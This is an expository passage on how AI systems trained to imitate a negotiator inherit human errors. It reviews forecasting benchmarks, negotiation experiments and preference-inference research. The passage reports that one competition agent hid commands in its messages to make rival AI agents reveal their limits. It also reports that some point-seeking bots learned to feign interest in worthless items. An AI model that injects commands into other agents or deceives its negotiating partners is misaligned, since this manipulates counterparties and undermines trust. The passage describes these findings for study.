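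Dominus warns that resembling a price doesn't prove that a system copied it, since two good forecasters will often agree. How the entries score when the market does badly is better evidence of shared mistakes. For each increase of 1 in the market's Brier score, the average entry's score rose by 0.67. An exact copy's score would have risen by 1, so the entries avoided about a third of the increase. The other two thirds weren't necessarily copied from the market, because an event that surprises everyone gives everyone a bad score.

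Forecasts about AI show the same ambiguity. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) that year. The AI systems may have learned this caution from people, or they may have made the same mistake independently by reasoning from past rates of progress, as people do.

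Researchers could separate these explanations by training two copies of a model on the same news, one with the crowd's forecasts and one without, and testing whether only the first repeats the crowd's mistakes. The ForecastBench comparison is similar, but it changes the information a model is given before it answers, not its training data.

### Questions about what people will decide

Overall scores combine questions about people's decisions with questions about physical and economic quantities. ForecastBench's split into data questions and market questions doesn't separate the two cleanly, because some data questions are about riots, which are people's actions, and some market questions are about epidemics. Still, AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026, about two months before one ranked above them on the market questions. The Forecasting Research Institute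 suggests that language models may have an advantage in looking up data and past frequencies, while market questions more often need judgment about new situations.

The clearest test on decisions concerns the interest rates set by US Federal Reserve officials. According to Dominus, the *Financial Times* had an AI system predict these decisions, and it did as well as the market but no better. The newspaper concluded that the AI couldn't tell when the market was wrong. Matching the market is still impressive, and rate decisions are probably a hard place to find errors, since officials hint at them in advance and traders have a lot of money at stake, whereas few people bet on what Tom will do.

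Hana's questions are also difficult because they are conditional. She needs to know what Tom will do *if* she makes a low offer. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts there thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but didn't want to guess whether the systems had passed an average smart person.

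A correct conditional forecast can also mislead her employer. In an earlier example, Tom would accept a low offer on 70% of days, and Hana could hear on the phone which days those were. If she made low offers only on those days, her records would show that he accepted every one. A system that learned from those outcomes could correctly forecast that Tom will accept if Hana makes a low offer. But if the system made low offers every day, he would refuse 30% of them. Training on outcomes doesn't remove this error, because the records contain only the offers Hana chose to make.

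Karger and colleagues describe the same problem for policies. Governments may impose mask mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster can expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still believe that masks save lives. They therefore asked about the effect of adopting a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on such questions using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

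Data on real political decisions are only starting to accumulate. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from experts, the Metaculus crowd and three AI companies side by side. It includes the experts' original forecasts and versions corrected for pessimism. An AI trained on the original forecasts could learn that pessimism, and the corrected versions could help detect it. However, the experts forecast only six of the events, the forecasters gave their probabilities on different dates, and the page doesn't yet score anyone's accuracy.

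## What happens when a system learns from expert negotiators?

A negotiator who misjudges the other side may never find out, whereas a forecaster who misjudges a government finds out when the question closes. Two people can sign a contract and be pleased with it even though they missed a deal that would have been better for both, and their mistake would look like a success in the records an AI would learn from.

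### The fixed-pie error

The best-known mistake of this kind is the *fixed-pie error*. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, define it as the assumption that the other party's interests are directly opposed to one's own.

Suppose Hana and Tom have to settle a delivery time and a price. She needs the hinges soon and he needs the money:

| Term | Points for Hana | Points for Tom |
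|---|---|---|
| Delivery in one week | 80 | 0 |
| Delivery in two weeks | 40 | 10 |
| Delivery in three weeks | 0 | 20 |
| Low price | 20 | 0 |
| Middle price | 10 | 40 |
| High price | 0 | 80 |

If they split the difference on both terms, each gets 50 points. If Hana pays the high price and Tom delivers in one week, each gets 80. But Hana assumes that Tom's points mirror her own, with slow delivery worth 80 to him and a high price only 20. She thinks the trade would give him only 20 points, so she doesn't propose it. Tom makes the same mistake about her, so they split the difference.

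Each of them believes there were 100 points to share and that they got half, and the deal gives them no reason to doubt this. An AI that copies Hana will also split the difference and get 30 points fewer per deal than the trade would give. Training on outcomes might not help, because the AI would get a reward of 50 for each compromise and would learn that the trade is worth 80 only if it tried something close to it.

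People can also fail to notice that both sides want the same thing. Hana and Tom might both prefer deliveries on Tuesdays, but if she assumes he prefers Fridays, they may settle on Thursdays. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) found that many negotiators made this mistake, and that it seemed unrelated to the fixed-pie error. An AI could therefore inherit one error from Hana without the other. According to *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2003), an article in the newsletter *Negotiation*, 39% of pairs missed the outcome they both preferred on at least one of two such issues. Many of the pairs that agreed on the outcome they both preferred believed they had beaten the other side.

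Thompson and Hastie also found that negotiators who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. An accurate view of Tom probably helps Hana earn more, although the early learners may have been better negotiators in other ways.

Kern, Brett and colleagues (2020), in *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations*, propose that people start with weaker fixed-pie beliefs when they negotiate in larger groups than when they negotiate in pairs. If so, an AI trained on Hana's talks with Tom might show a stronger fixed-pie bias in a three-way deal than she would.

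### An imitator that gave in too easily

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) compares a small neural network trained to imitate human negotiators with versions built to get a good result. The negotiators were online workers, not experts, and earned 15 cents per conversation, plus 5 cents for a maximum score.

Two workers had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each saw only their own values for the items, which added up to 10 points for the whole set, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. In 5,808 conversations, the workers reached a deal 80.1% of the time and averaged 6.0 points. In about 23% of the deals, one worker could have scored more without lowering the other's score. The fixed-pie error may explain some of these deals, but nobody asked the workers what they thought their partners wanted.

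The basic network learned to predict every word of these conversations, including the partner's. Lewis and colleagues then improved it in two ways:

- *Goal-based training* used reinforcement learning. The network negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitator and learned from the points it won.
- *Simulated continuations* left the network unchanged but altered how it chose a message. It drafted ten candidates, imagined five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the one with the highest average score.

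The researchers tested each version against the imitator and against people. Failed negotiations count as zero except in the last column:

| Version | Score against the imitator | Score against people | People's score | Deals with people | Score per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Goal-based training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
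| Simulated continuations | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

The imitator scored 4.7 against people, who had averaged 6.0 against each other. It negotiated less firmly than the people it learned from, so at least part of the problem was a copying error.

Lewis and colleagues point out that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so acceptance can be the most likely message even when it isn't the most likely decision. Suppose people accept a certain offer 40% of the time, always by writing "deal", and otherwise make one of 12 counteroffers, each with a probability of 5%. The researchers sampled words at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling them. If the same were done to whole messages, the imitator would accept with probability 0.16 / (0.16 + 12 × 0.0025), or 84%. A low temperature helped the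 chess models by removing blunders, but here it can make the imitator accept much more often than people do. The study didn't measure how much of the imitator's softness came from this.

A poor model of the partner was probably not the main reason the imitator gave in. Adding simulated continuations raised its score per deal with people from 6.2 to 7.1, using the same network and the same predictions of the partner's words. The imitator already contained information that could have raised its score, but imitation training did not reward using it.

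The partner model caused problems once the system started to pursue points. The version with both improvements reached a deal 94.4% of the time with the imitator but only 57.2% of the time with people. It had learned to repeat the same demand, because the imitator it practised with gave in easily. People often walked away with nothing rather than give in. When those failed negotiations are counted, this version did no better against people than the plain imitator did.

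Some versions also began messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which annoyed people. In the training data, messages that start this way usually come just before the end of a conversation. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network therefore predicted that the words would help close a deal.

The versions that pursued points sometimes pretended to want a worthless item and later gave it up as a concession. Nobody programmed this trick, and a system can find it by trial and error without reasoning about what the partner believes.

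### How much reasoning about the other side helps

*Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) tests whether thinking about the other side's thoughts improves bargaining, using agents programmed with different orders of theory of mind. The agents didn't copy anyone, so the researchers knew exactly how each one reasoned.

The agents played Colored Trails, a board game in which each player has a secret destination and four coloured chips. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of the same colour, so the players take turns proposing swaps. A swap can help both players if they need different colours. A player gets 100 points for each step towards the destination, another 500 for reaching it and 50 for each unused chip.

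*Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge, 2015) explains how the agents bargain. A zero-order agent learns which offers its partner tends to accept, without considering why. A first-order agent puts itself in its partner's place. If the partner asks for a striped chip, the agent infers that the partner's route crosses a striped tile. A second-order agent also considers what its partner can infer from its offers. It may make an offer it expects the partner to refuse, because the offer shows which chips it needs and may lead to a better counteroffer.

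When two zero-order agents negotiated, each did better by adjusting its offers more slowly than the other. If neither adjusted at all, they never agreed. Replacing one of them with a first-order agent prevented this breakdown because the first-order agent made concessions, but its stubborn zero-order partner got most of the benefit.

Second-order agents usually outscored first-order ones. When two second-order agents negotiated, they divided the gains fairly evenly, and each agent's best way of adjusting was also best for the pair. However, the best-matched pair of zero-order agents gained more in total than any pair of second-order agents.

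The agents also made a mistake that resembles false consensus. Each assumed its partner adjusted offers as quickly as it did. A slow-adjusting first-order agent therefore expected a stubborn partner, decided negotiating wasn't worthwhile, and left before making an offer, even when the partner would have compromised. Second-order agents made the same assumption but did well even when it was wrong.

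The researchers then had 27 students play eight games against each kind of agent. The students scored 60 points more than the zero-order agents but 50 points fewer than the first-order agents, even though first-order agents had ended up with the smaller share when paired with zero-order agents. Students' scores didn't differ significantly from those of second-order agents, and the deals in these games tended to come closest to leaving no possible gains unclaimed.

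The students also made more second-order offers when they faced a second-order agent, though nobody had told them that their opponents reasoned differently. Hana may also reason more deeply with a clever supplier than with a simple one. An AI trained only on her emails to simple suppliers would then learn only her simpler way of bargaining, and might use it with the clever supplier too.

In later simulations, de Weerd found that theory of mind helped agents more when more features of the environment changed over time, and that agents without it had more trouble predicting others in those environments. This suggests that deeper reasoning would be more useful in Hana's work over a year of changing orders and steel prices than in a single sale.

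### Working out what the other side wants

Language models can often infer preferences from offers alone. In *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025) prompted eight models to do this without training them on negotiations. The models read the offers of simulated agents that conceded roughly as people do, and estimated how much each agent valued each issue and option. The researchers used these estimates to rank every possible deal and compared that ranking with the agent's true ranking.

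For comparison, they used two older methods that count repeated offers. In the simpler one, an issue gains 1 − t points each time the agent repeats its demand on that issue, where t is the share of the available time that has passed. Suppose Tom makes offers at times 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If he changes his price only in the last offer, price gains 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25 points. If he changes the delivery date twice and then repeats it, delivery gains 0.25. Price therefore gets 83% of the points, which is close to its true weight of 80% in the earlier example. Hana could have done this calculation by hand and found her fixed-pie error.

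These are the correlations between the estimated and true rankings:

| Negotiation | Best of eight language models | Simpler counting method | Other counting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Fruit | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Holiday | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Island | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally do better, except where the two sides' interests conflict strongly, as in the Island negotiation. But the best model differs from one negotiation to another. Averaged over all five negotiations, the simpler counting method scored 0.78, and no language model scored above 0.76. The language models did estimate more accurately how much better one deal was than another. In the car negotiation, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the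 simpler method.

The simulated agents made offers but didn't talk. In a real negotiation, Tom might say that he can't wait long for payment. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that keeps a list of possible preferences, uses a language model to interpret what the other side says, and updates the probability of each possibility from the words and offers together.

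### Knowing what the other side wants without using it

Hana's fixed-pie error costs her money because she is wrong about what Tom wants. A language model can know what he wants and still make a poor deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, prompted copies of Qwen3-235B to negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery and colour. Some of the copies received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. A score of 0 means the worst acceptable deal and 1 the best possible one:

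| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller showed no sign of the gain one would expect from better information and did 0.044 worse, though with only 100 negotiations per row, that drop could be due to chance.

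The models could interpret the list but used it poorly when making offers. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers had correctly named more than 70% of the seller's top priorities and preferred directions in their written reasoning, counting everything they had mentioned so far. But sellers tended to move towards their estimate of the buyer's preferences without asking for enough in return. On average, the final price differed by less than $1,000 between talks where the seller gave up its preferred model or interior and talks where the buyer did. The price depended much more on the first figure anyone mentioned than on the priority either side gave to price.

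Training models to be helpful might explain why an informed seller treats the buyer's wishes as requests. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the same model played the buyers, who tended to hold back what the seller wanted. The model may have been imitating the salespeople and customers in its training text. Cosentino and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

The researchers tested a simple remedy, requiring both sides to state before each offer what they would concede and what they wanted in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, this requirement raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and didn't make the deals more efficient. Individual offers looked sensible but didn't fit together over several turns. The researchers suggest that models need to search through sequences of offers or train on whole negotiations.

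*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) uses a version of this search. One copy of a language model reads the history, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part, so that the negotiator can try out offers before making one. Lewis and colleagues simulated continuations in much the same way, but their simulated partner behaved like an average worker. A partner based on Tom's past replies might show an AI Hana that he walks away from repeated demands, if he has done so before.

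### Learning from instructions

A company can also pass on an expert's skill to a model through written instructions instead of thousands of recorded negotiations. But models don't always follow instructions as strongly as intended.

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), Yadav, Lan and colleagues had six language models play 2,700 *ultimatum games*, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the proposer could make another offer, up to five rounds in all. The researchers prompted the players to be greedy, fair or selfless, and sometimes also to reason about their own beliefs and aims, the other player's, or both.

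Proposers came closest to the researchers' idea of human behaviour when they reasoned about the other player, and responders accepted offers in the most human-like way when they reasoned about both players. The baseline for both comparisons was ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Compared with this, reasoning about the other player reduced the proposers' average deviation by 0.16, but giving no reasoning instructions reduced it by almost as much, 0.14. Most of the differences between reasoning methods disappeared when the researchers accounted for similarities between repeated games.

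Models told to be greedy chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games but settled for 60% to 64% of the money on average, less than the 70% or more that the researchers expected from a greedy person. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes them play the role less greedily, but they didn't test versions without this training. An AI told to bargain as hard as Hana might similarly choose her strategy but concede more than she would. The study compared the models with human ranges drawn from earlier research, so it can't show whether they repeated any particular person's mistakes.

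*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people with varying negotiation experience wrote instructions for the same model, GPT-4o mini. The resulting agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. Agents with warmer instructions made more deals but got less from each one. Where the negotiation covered several issues, the extra deals more than made up for the smaller gains. The hard bargainers in the study by Lewis and colleagues faced the same trade-off and lost about as much from failed talks as they gained from better terms.

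The overall winner's instructions required the agent to prepare before negotiating, which included working out what the other side might want and what each side knew. The agent reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for its own gains, the joint gains and the other side's satisfaction. This fits Thompson and Hastie's finding about learning the other side's interests early. But the instructions also covered prices, goals and strategy, so the result doesn't show how much considering the other side contributed.

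The agent that took the most value for itself instead hid commands in its messages that made other agents reveal what they were prepared to offer, and then pressed them for those terms. It didn't have to infer their preferences, but they rated it among the worst partners in the competition. A human supplier has no reason to try such commands on a human buyer, so an AI trained only on Hana's correspondence would have no example of how to respond to them.

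## Can the person's errors about others be removed while keeping the person's aims?

An AI that copies Hana repeats her mistakes about Tom, and an AI trained only on results ignores anything she cares about that the reward leaves out. Her employer would prefer an AI that pursues her aims but uses the best available model of Tom. To build it, engineers would have to separate her aims from her beliefs about other people and from her way of planning, and then replace only the beliefs.

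*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the search for a person's aims in a record of their actions. An algorithm looks for a reward that would explain those actions, usually assuming that the person pursued it fairly well. In *The steering problem*, Christiano notes that an AI much better informed than the person would also need to understand the person's limits and errors.

### One offer, two explanations

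In the earlier example, Tom would accept the low offer with probability 0.7, but Hana thinks the probability is 0.4. The low offer is worth 10 to her if he accepts it and nothing if he doesn't, so she values it at 4. She therefore makes the high offer, which is always worth 5.

A more cautious Hana might know that the probability is 0.7 but dread a refusal, because it could mean weeks of looking for another supplier. If she counts a refusal as −10, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 to her, so she makes the high offer too. An AI with an accurate model of Tom should make the low offer for the mistaken Hana and the high offer for the cautious one. But it can't tell from their offers which Hana it is working for.

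A large order might distinguish the mistaken Hana from the cautious one. Suppose the low offer is worth 20 if Tom accepts, and the high offer is worth 9. The mistaken Hana values the low offer at 0.4 × 20 = 8 and still makes the high one. The cautious Hana values it at 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 and switches to the low one.

This test assumes that she dreads a refusal equally on every order. If her dread grows with the order, so that she counts this refusal as −20, she values the low offer at 14 − 6 = 8, as the mistaken Hana does. If she always counts a refusal as −x when the prize is x, she values the low offer at 0.7x − 0.3x = 0.4x, and no order will distinguish her from the mistaken Hana.

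Economists have the same problem when they infer what people want from their choices. If Hana faces ten situations with two possible offers in each, ten probabilities describe her behaviour completely. By the count in Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describing her aims, her patience and her beliefs about what follows each offer takes 211 numbers, so many combinations fit her behaviour equally well.

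Researchers therefore add assumptions. A common one, *rational expectations*, is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This assumption would serve Hana badly because she is wrong about Tom. The AI would mistake her error for an aim, concluding that she dreads refusals, and would keep making high offers on her behalf.

Assuming that a person's aims are known works better when the aims are obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game. With some further restrictions on what the servers could believe, the researchers could work out how each server thought serve direction affected the chance of winning. A buyer's aims are less obvious than a tennis player's. Rawat and Rust also warn that a model with a wrong assumption about rewards can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict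 behaviour when circumstances change.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't work out an irrational person's aims just by choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do. They describe a person as a set of aims plus a procedure that turns those aims into actions and includes all of the person's beliefs and biases.

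Without limits on the procedure that turns aims into actions, any aims fit any behaviour. Hana might want to bankrupt her firm but follow a procedure that makes the same sensible offers whatever she wants. Even if the AI knew what she would do in every possible situation, it couldn't tell which aims were hers, so watching her for longer can't help.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the aims and the procedure. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

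- Hana wants nothing, and her procedure just produces her usual offers.
- She wants to make exactly the offers she makes, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid making exactly those offers, and always fails.

Any explanation that fits Hana's offers must contain enough information to reproduce them. These three contain little else, so almost no explanation can be shorter. A sensible explanation must also specify the size of each of her errors, which probably makes it longer. Every sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which Hana has the reverse aims and is reliably bad at pursuing them.

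The proof for the absurd explanations depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could make any explanation short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, because human biases are hard to specify and people disagree a lot about what is rational.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she is probably behind. The two explanations give her opposite aims and opposite beliefs about Bob's hand, but both predict that she calls. Seeing the steps of her reasoning would show which explanation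 is right, but only to someone who knew what each step represented.

### How people manage it

People still work out what others want, and they often agree. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong describes someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face. Nearly everyone would say that this person is probably angry with you, and the person who threw the punch would most likely agree. He attributes this agreement to evolution, which gave people similar mental machinery for judging themselves and others. He suggests building an AI to assume that one person's view of another's aims and rationality is evidence about what those aims and that rationality really are.

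Hana's employer could use the assumption by asking a colleague who has worked beside her for years whether she is being cautious or is wrong about Tom. The colleague would know many things her emails leave out. But a colleague who also thinks Tom refuses low offers will see nothing wrong with her high offers. So this evidence is better for identifying her aims than for finding mistakes the whole office shares.

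Armstrong has also imagined an alien who shares none of this machinery and assumes that people are sincere only when they speak in public and with strong emotion. If we calmly explain her mistake in private, she dismisses the explanation as insincere. If we shout it in public, she notices that we are putting on an act. A wrong starting assumption can therefore persist despite a lot of evidence. Some readers found her confidence implausible, since a careful observer would be unsure about such a strange species.

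An AI trained on human writing starts much closer to us than the alien does. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice. Hana's employer can safely rule out that she wants nothing or wants to ruin the firm. Deciding whether Hana is mistaken or cautious is harder, but it is a much smaller problem than the one in the theorem. An assumption that separates the two explanations can be tested on orders the AI hasn't seen.

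### Inferring aims and beliefs together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built assumptions of this kind into an algorithm. Their model of a person includes what the person values, what the person believes, how strongly immediate rewards tempt the person, and how random the person's choices are. It gives each action a probability proportional to

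exp(α × the value the person expects from it)

where the person's own beliefs determine the expected value, true or not. A larger α means more consistent choices. The algorithm then compares many possible people and gives each a probability proportional to

prior probability × the probability that this person would have acted as observed

Their test cases were short walks to lunch on a map. In one, somebody takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian cafe. The walker may have wanted noodles and falsely believed that the shop was open, or may have taken the long route to avoid being tempted by a donut shop. The researchers asked 40 people to explain the walk in their own words and sorted the answers into four types of explanation. People and the algorithm agreed on the three most likely types.

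In another case, the walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The algorithm still gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the cafe, because the one trip to the cafe looked like an effort to avoid temptation. A version that didn't model temptation concluded that the walker preferred donuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, which is too close to half to support either conclusion strongly. That percentage is also not directly comparable to the 0.59, which measures the algorithm's confidence rather than a share of people. The study could test only whether the algorithm agreed with human judges, because nobody knew what the imaginary walker really wanted.

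The false beliefs in these examples are about shops, but the same method applies to beliefs about Tom. Suppose the AI initially considers Hana equally likely to be mistaken or cautious, and α is 1. A high offer on an ordinary order doesn't change these probabilities, because the mistaken Hana and the cautious Hana both value the low offer at 4. If she makes the low offer on the large order, and her dread doesn't depend on the order's size, the probability that she is cautious rises to 77%.

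The AI can also act well before it is sure which explanation of Hana is right. Given Tom's true behaviour, a low offer on an ordinary order is worth 7 to the mistaken Hana and 4 to the cautious one. If the two are equally likely, the low offer averages 5.5, so the AI should choose it over the high offer, which is worth 5. If the cautious Hana is 77% likely, the low offer averages 4.7, so the AI should make the high offer. An algorithm that settled on one explanation too early could not weigh the two in this way.

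Real correspondence would make the calculation much harder. The algorithm would need information about what Hana had seen before each offer, and explicit records of who learned what could help supply it. It would also need a list of possible biases, and it would wrongly treat any bias missing from the list as a belief or an aim.

### Drivers who misjudge each other

*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) applied a similar idea to real drivers, who have to predict one another. It used a version of level-k reasoning in which drivers usually choose the best response. A level-0 driver treats the other car as a stationary object. The algorithm estimated each driver's level together with how much the driver cared about progress, comfort and safety.

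It learned from 30 recordings of one car merging into another's lane and then had to reproduce 15 new ones:

| Assumption about the drivers | Correct decisions to yield or not | Average distance from the real paths |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an unknown level | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone reasons one level deep | 73% | 17.38 |
| One leads and the other follows | 60% | 24.02 |

With 15 test cases, the percentages probably mean 14, 11 and 9 correct, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures.

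The assumption about reasoning also changed the aims the algorithm inferred. When it estimated each driver's level of reasoning, it inferred that drivers already in the lane cared mostly about progress and comfort. When it assumed that everyone reasons one level deep, the same recordings made both drivers seem to care mostly about safety and comfort. Tian and colleagues find the first result more plausible, since drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to the others. But nobody asked the drivers what they cared about, and a model can reproduce a merge well while being wrong about why it happened.

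Some behaviour can't reveal a person's level of reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives a bargaining example in which two players divide ten items. A level-0 player always asks for six, a level-1 player responds by asking for the other four, and a level-2 player responds to that by asking for six. Anyone who sees a request for six can't tell whether the player thought two steps ahead or not at all.

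Drivers at any level of reasoning can also be wrong about what other drivers want. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) comes closest to separating Hana's aims from her beliefs about Tom. In its simulation, one car wants to move into a lane that another car occupies. Each driver misjudges which lane the other wants, so both drive too cautiously and get stuck. An observer who assumes that drivers know each other's aims would conclude that both want to stay where they are.

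The method assumes that each driver plans a route for both cars, based on their own aim and a guess about the other driver's aim, and then follows only their own part of the plan. It adjusts its estimates of these aims and guesses until the route each driver plans for their own car matches how that car moved.

At first the method explained the deadlock wrongly, inferring that each driver thought the other was heading for the middle of the road. Once a car began to change lanes, the method found that driver's real misjudgment. It never fully determined the other driver's guess, because that guess stopped affecting how the car moved once the two cars had separated. Khan and colleagues also proved that the measure of fit isn't convex, so an explanation that no small change can improve may not be the best one overall. They expect the algorithm to find several such explanations, and it can get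 stuck on a wrong one. How to choose between them remains an open problem.

As with the separated cars, Hana's offers on ordinary orders don't show exactly what she believes about Tom. She makes the high offer whether she puts his chance of accepting the low one at 0.4 or at 0.1, but the difference may matter on the next unusual order. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) makes the general point that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world, which limits predictions about the agent in new situations. The problem is still open for more realistic settings. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers the rewards of several interacting agents but leaves inferring their internal beliefs at the same time to future work.

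### When Hana is still learning

Hana's beliefs about Tom may change while the AI watches her. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning to choose well. They first assumed only that the learner's average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. Under this assumption, an observer can do nearly as well as the learner by treating the learner's latest choice as the best one, but no method is guaranteed to find out how much the learner values each option.

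An AI needs those values if it is going to use a different model of Tom. Suppose Hana has learned that Tom accepts 70% of low offers, and she now makes them. If his rate falls to 60% and she counts a refusal as 0, she should continue, since the low offer is still worth 6. If she counts a refusal as −5, she should stop, because the low offer's value has dropped from 5.5 to 4. Her latest choice doesn't show how she counts a refusal.

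Abdel Sadek and colleagues could recover the values under stronger assumptions, that the person's own estimates become accurate and that better options become more likely choices in a known way. Neither fits the mistaken Hana, because she never makes a low offer and so never finds out that Tom would accept it.

### Giving Hana a better forecast

Hana's employer could also tell her that Tom accepts 70% of low offers. If she then switches to low offers, her belief was the problem. If she believes the figure and still makes high offers, she probably dreads a refusal. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a similar approach for robots that learn from demonstrations. A person who ignores a feature of a task may not care about it or may not have been paying attention to it. The method draws the person's attention to the feature, collects new demonstrations, and doesn't assume that the person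 paid the same attention to it in the old ones.

An AI can then imitate Hana as she works with the forecast, so nobody has to infer her aims. *Against mimicry* proposes imitating a person helped by an AI to overcome the person's lack of skill, and the same method can also correct her beliefs. The table shows the AI's offer on an ordinary order under this and other approaches. The right offer is low for the mistaken Hana and high for the cautious one.

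| What the AI does | Mistaken Hana | Cautious Hana |
|---|---|---|
| Copies her past offers | High | High |
| Assumes her beliefs are true and infers her aims | High | High |
| Assumes she cares only about profit | Low | Low |
| Copies her after she has seen a forecast she trusts | Low | High |
| Makes the offer she approves of without a forecast | High | High |
| Makes the offer she approves of with a forecast she trusts | Low | High |

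The result depends largely on how much Hana trusts the forecast. If she takes a weighted average of its 0.7 and her own 0.4, she will switch to the low offer only if she gives the forecast more than a third of the weight. If she gives it a quarter, her new belief is 0.475, she makes the high offer, and the AI learns to do the same. The forecast can also be wrong. Even a forecast trained on outcomes will mislead her if its training data came only from days when she had good reason to make a low offer.

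The AI also needs to see the forecast that she saw. Otherwise it will learn how often she makes low offers but not when. Her emails from before she had the forecast are a poor guide to what she does with it, so her employer would have to collect new ones.

Her wrong beliefs can still determine which forecasts she asks for. In the earlier negotiation, the fixed-pie error kept her from proposing a high price in return for delivery in one week, a trade that was better for both sides. If she has to choose which deals the tool assesses, she won't ask about this one, and an AI that imitates her and the tool together won't learn to propose it.

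### Asking for her approval

An AI can suggest deals that Hana would never think of if it chooses the action she would rate most highly, rather than the one she would take. *Against mimicry* proposes this approach as one option for the block-stacking robot, which could then get a high score for stacking slowly.

In the negotiation, the AI could suggest the high price for quick delivery, but Hana's score would still depend on what she believes about Tom. If she thinks he would refuse, she will give the deal a low score, and the AI will drop it. A forecast that he would accept could change her mind, since the deal is better for her than splitting the difference. So with approval, Hana doesn't have to come up with the deal herself, but she still needs an accurate forecast of Tom's response to judge it.

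Her employer could instead have her rate results after Tom has answered, so that her belief about whether he will accept no longer matters. The mistaken Hana would give a low offer 10 when he accepts and 0 when he refuses, or 7 on average. The cautious Hana would give 10 and −10, or 4 on average. The AI would learn to make the right offer for each, but it would have to try some low offers first, and Tom would refuse some of them.

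In *The steering problem*, Christiano warns that an AI which maximises someone's satisfaction will get whatever the evaluation measures, and that thorough evaluation takes a lot of resources. Suppose Tom accepts low offers politely but resents them, and each one he accepts makes him more likely to drop Hana as a customer, an average loss to her of 4. An accepted low offer is then worth 6 to her instead of 10, so low offers average 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, less than the 5 from a high offer. If Hana mistakes his politeness for contentment, she will keep rating accepted low offers 10, and the AI will keep making them.

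## What follows for the safety of systems built to imitate people?

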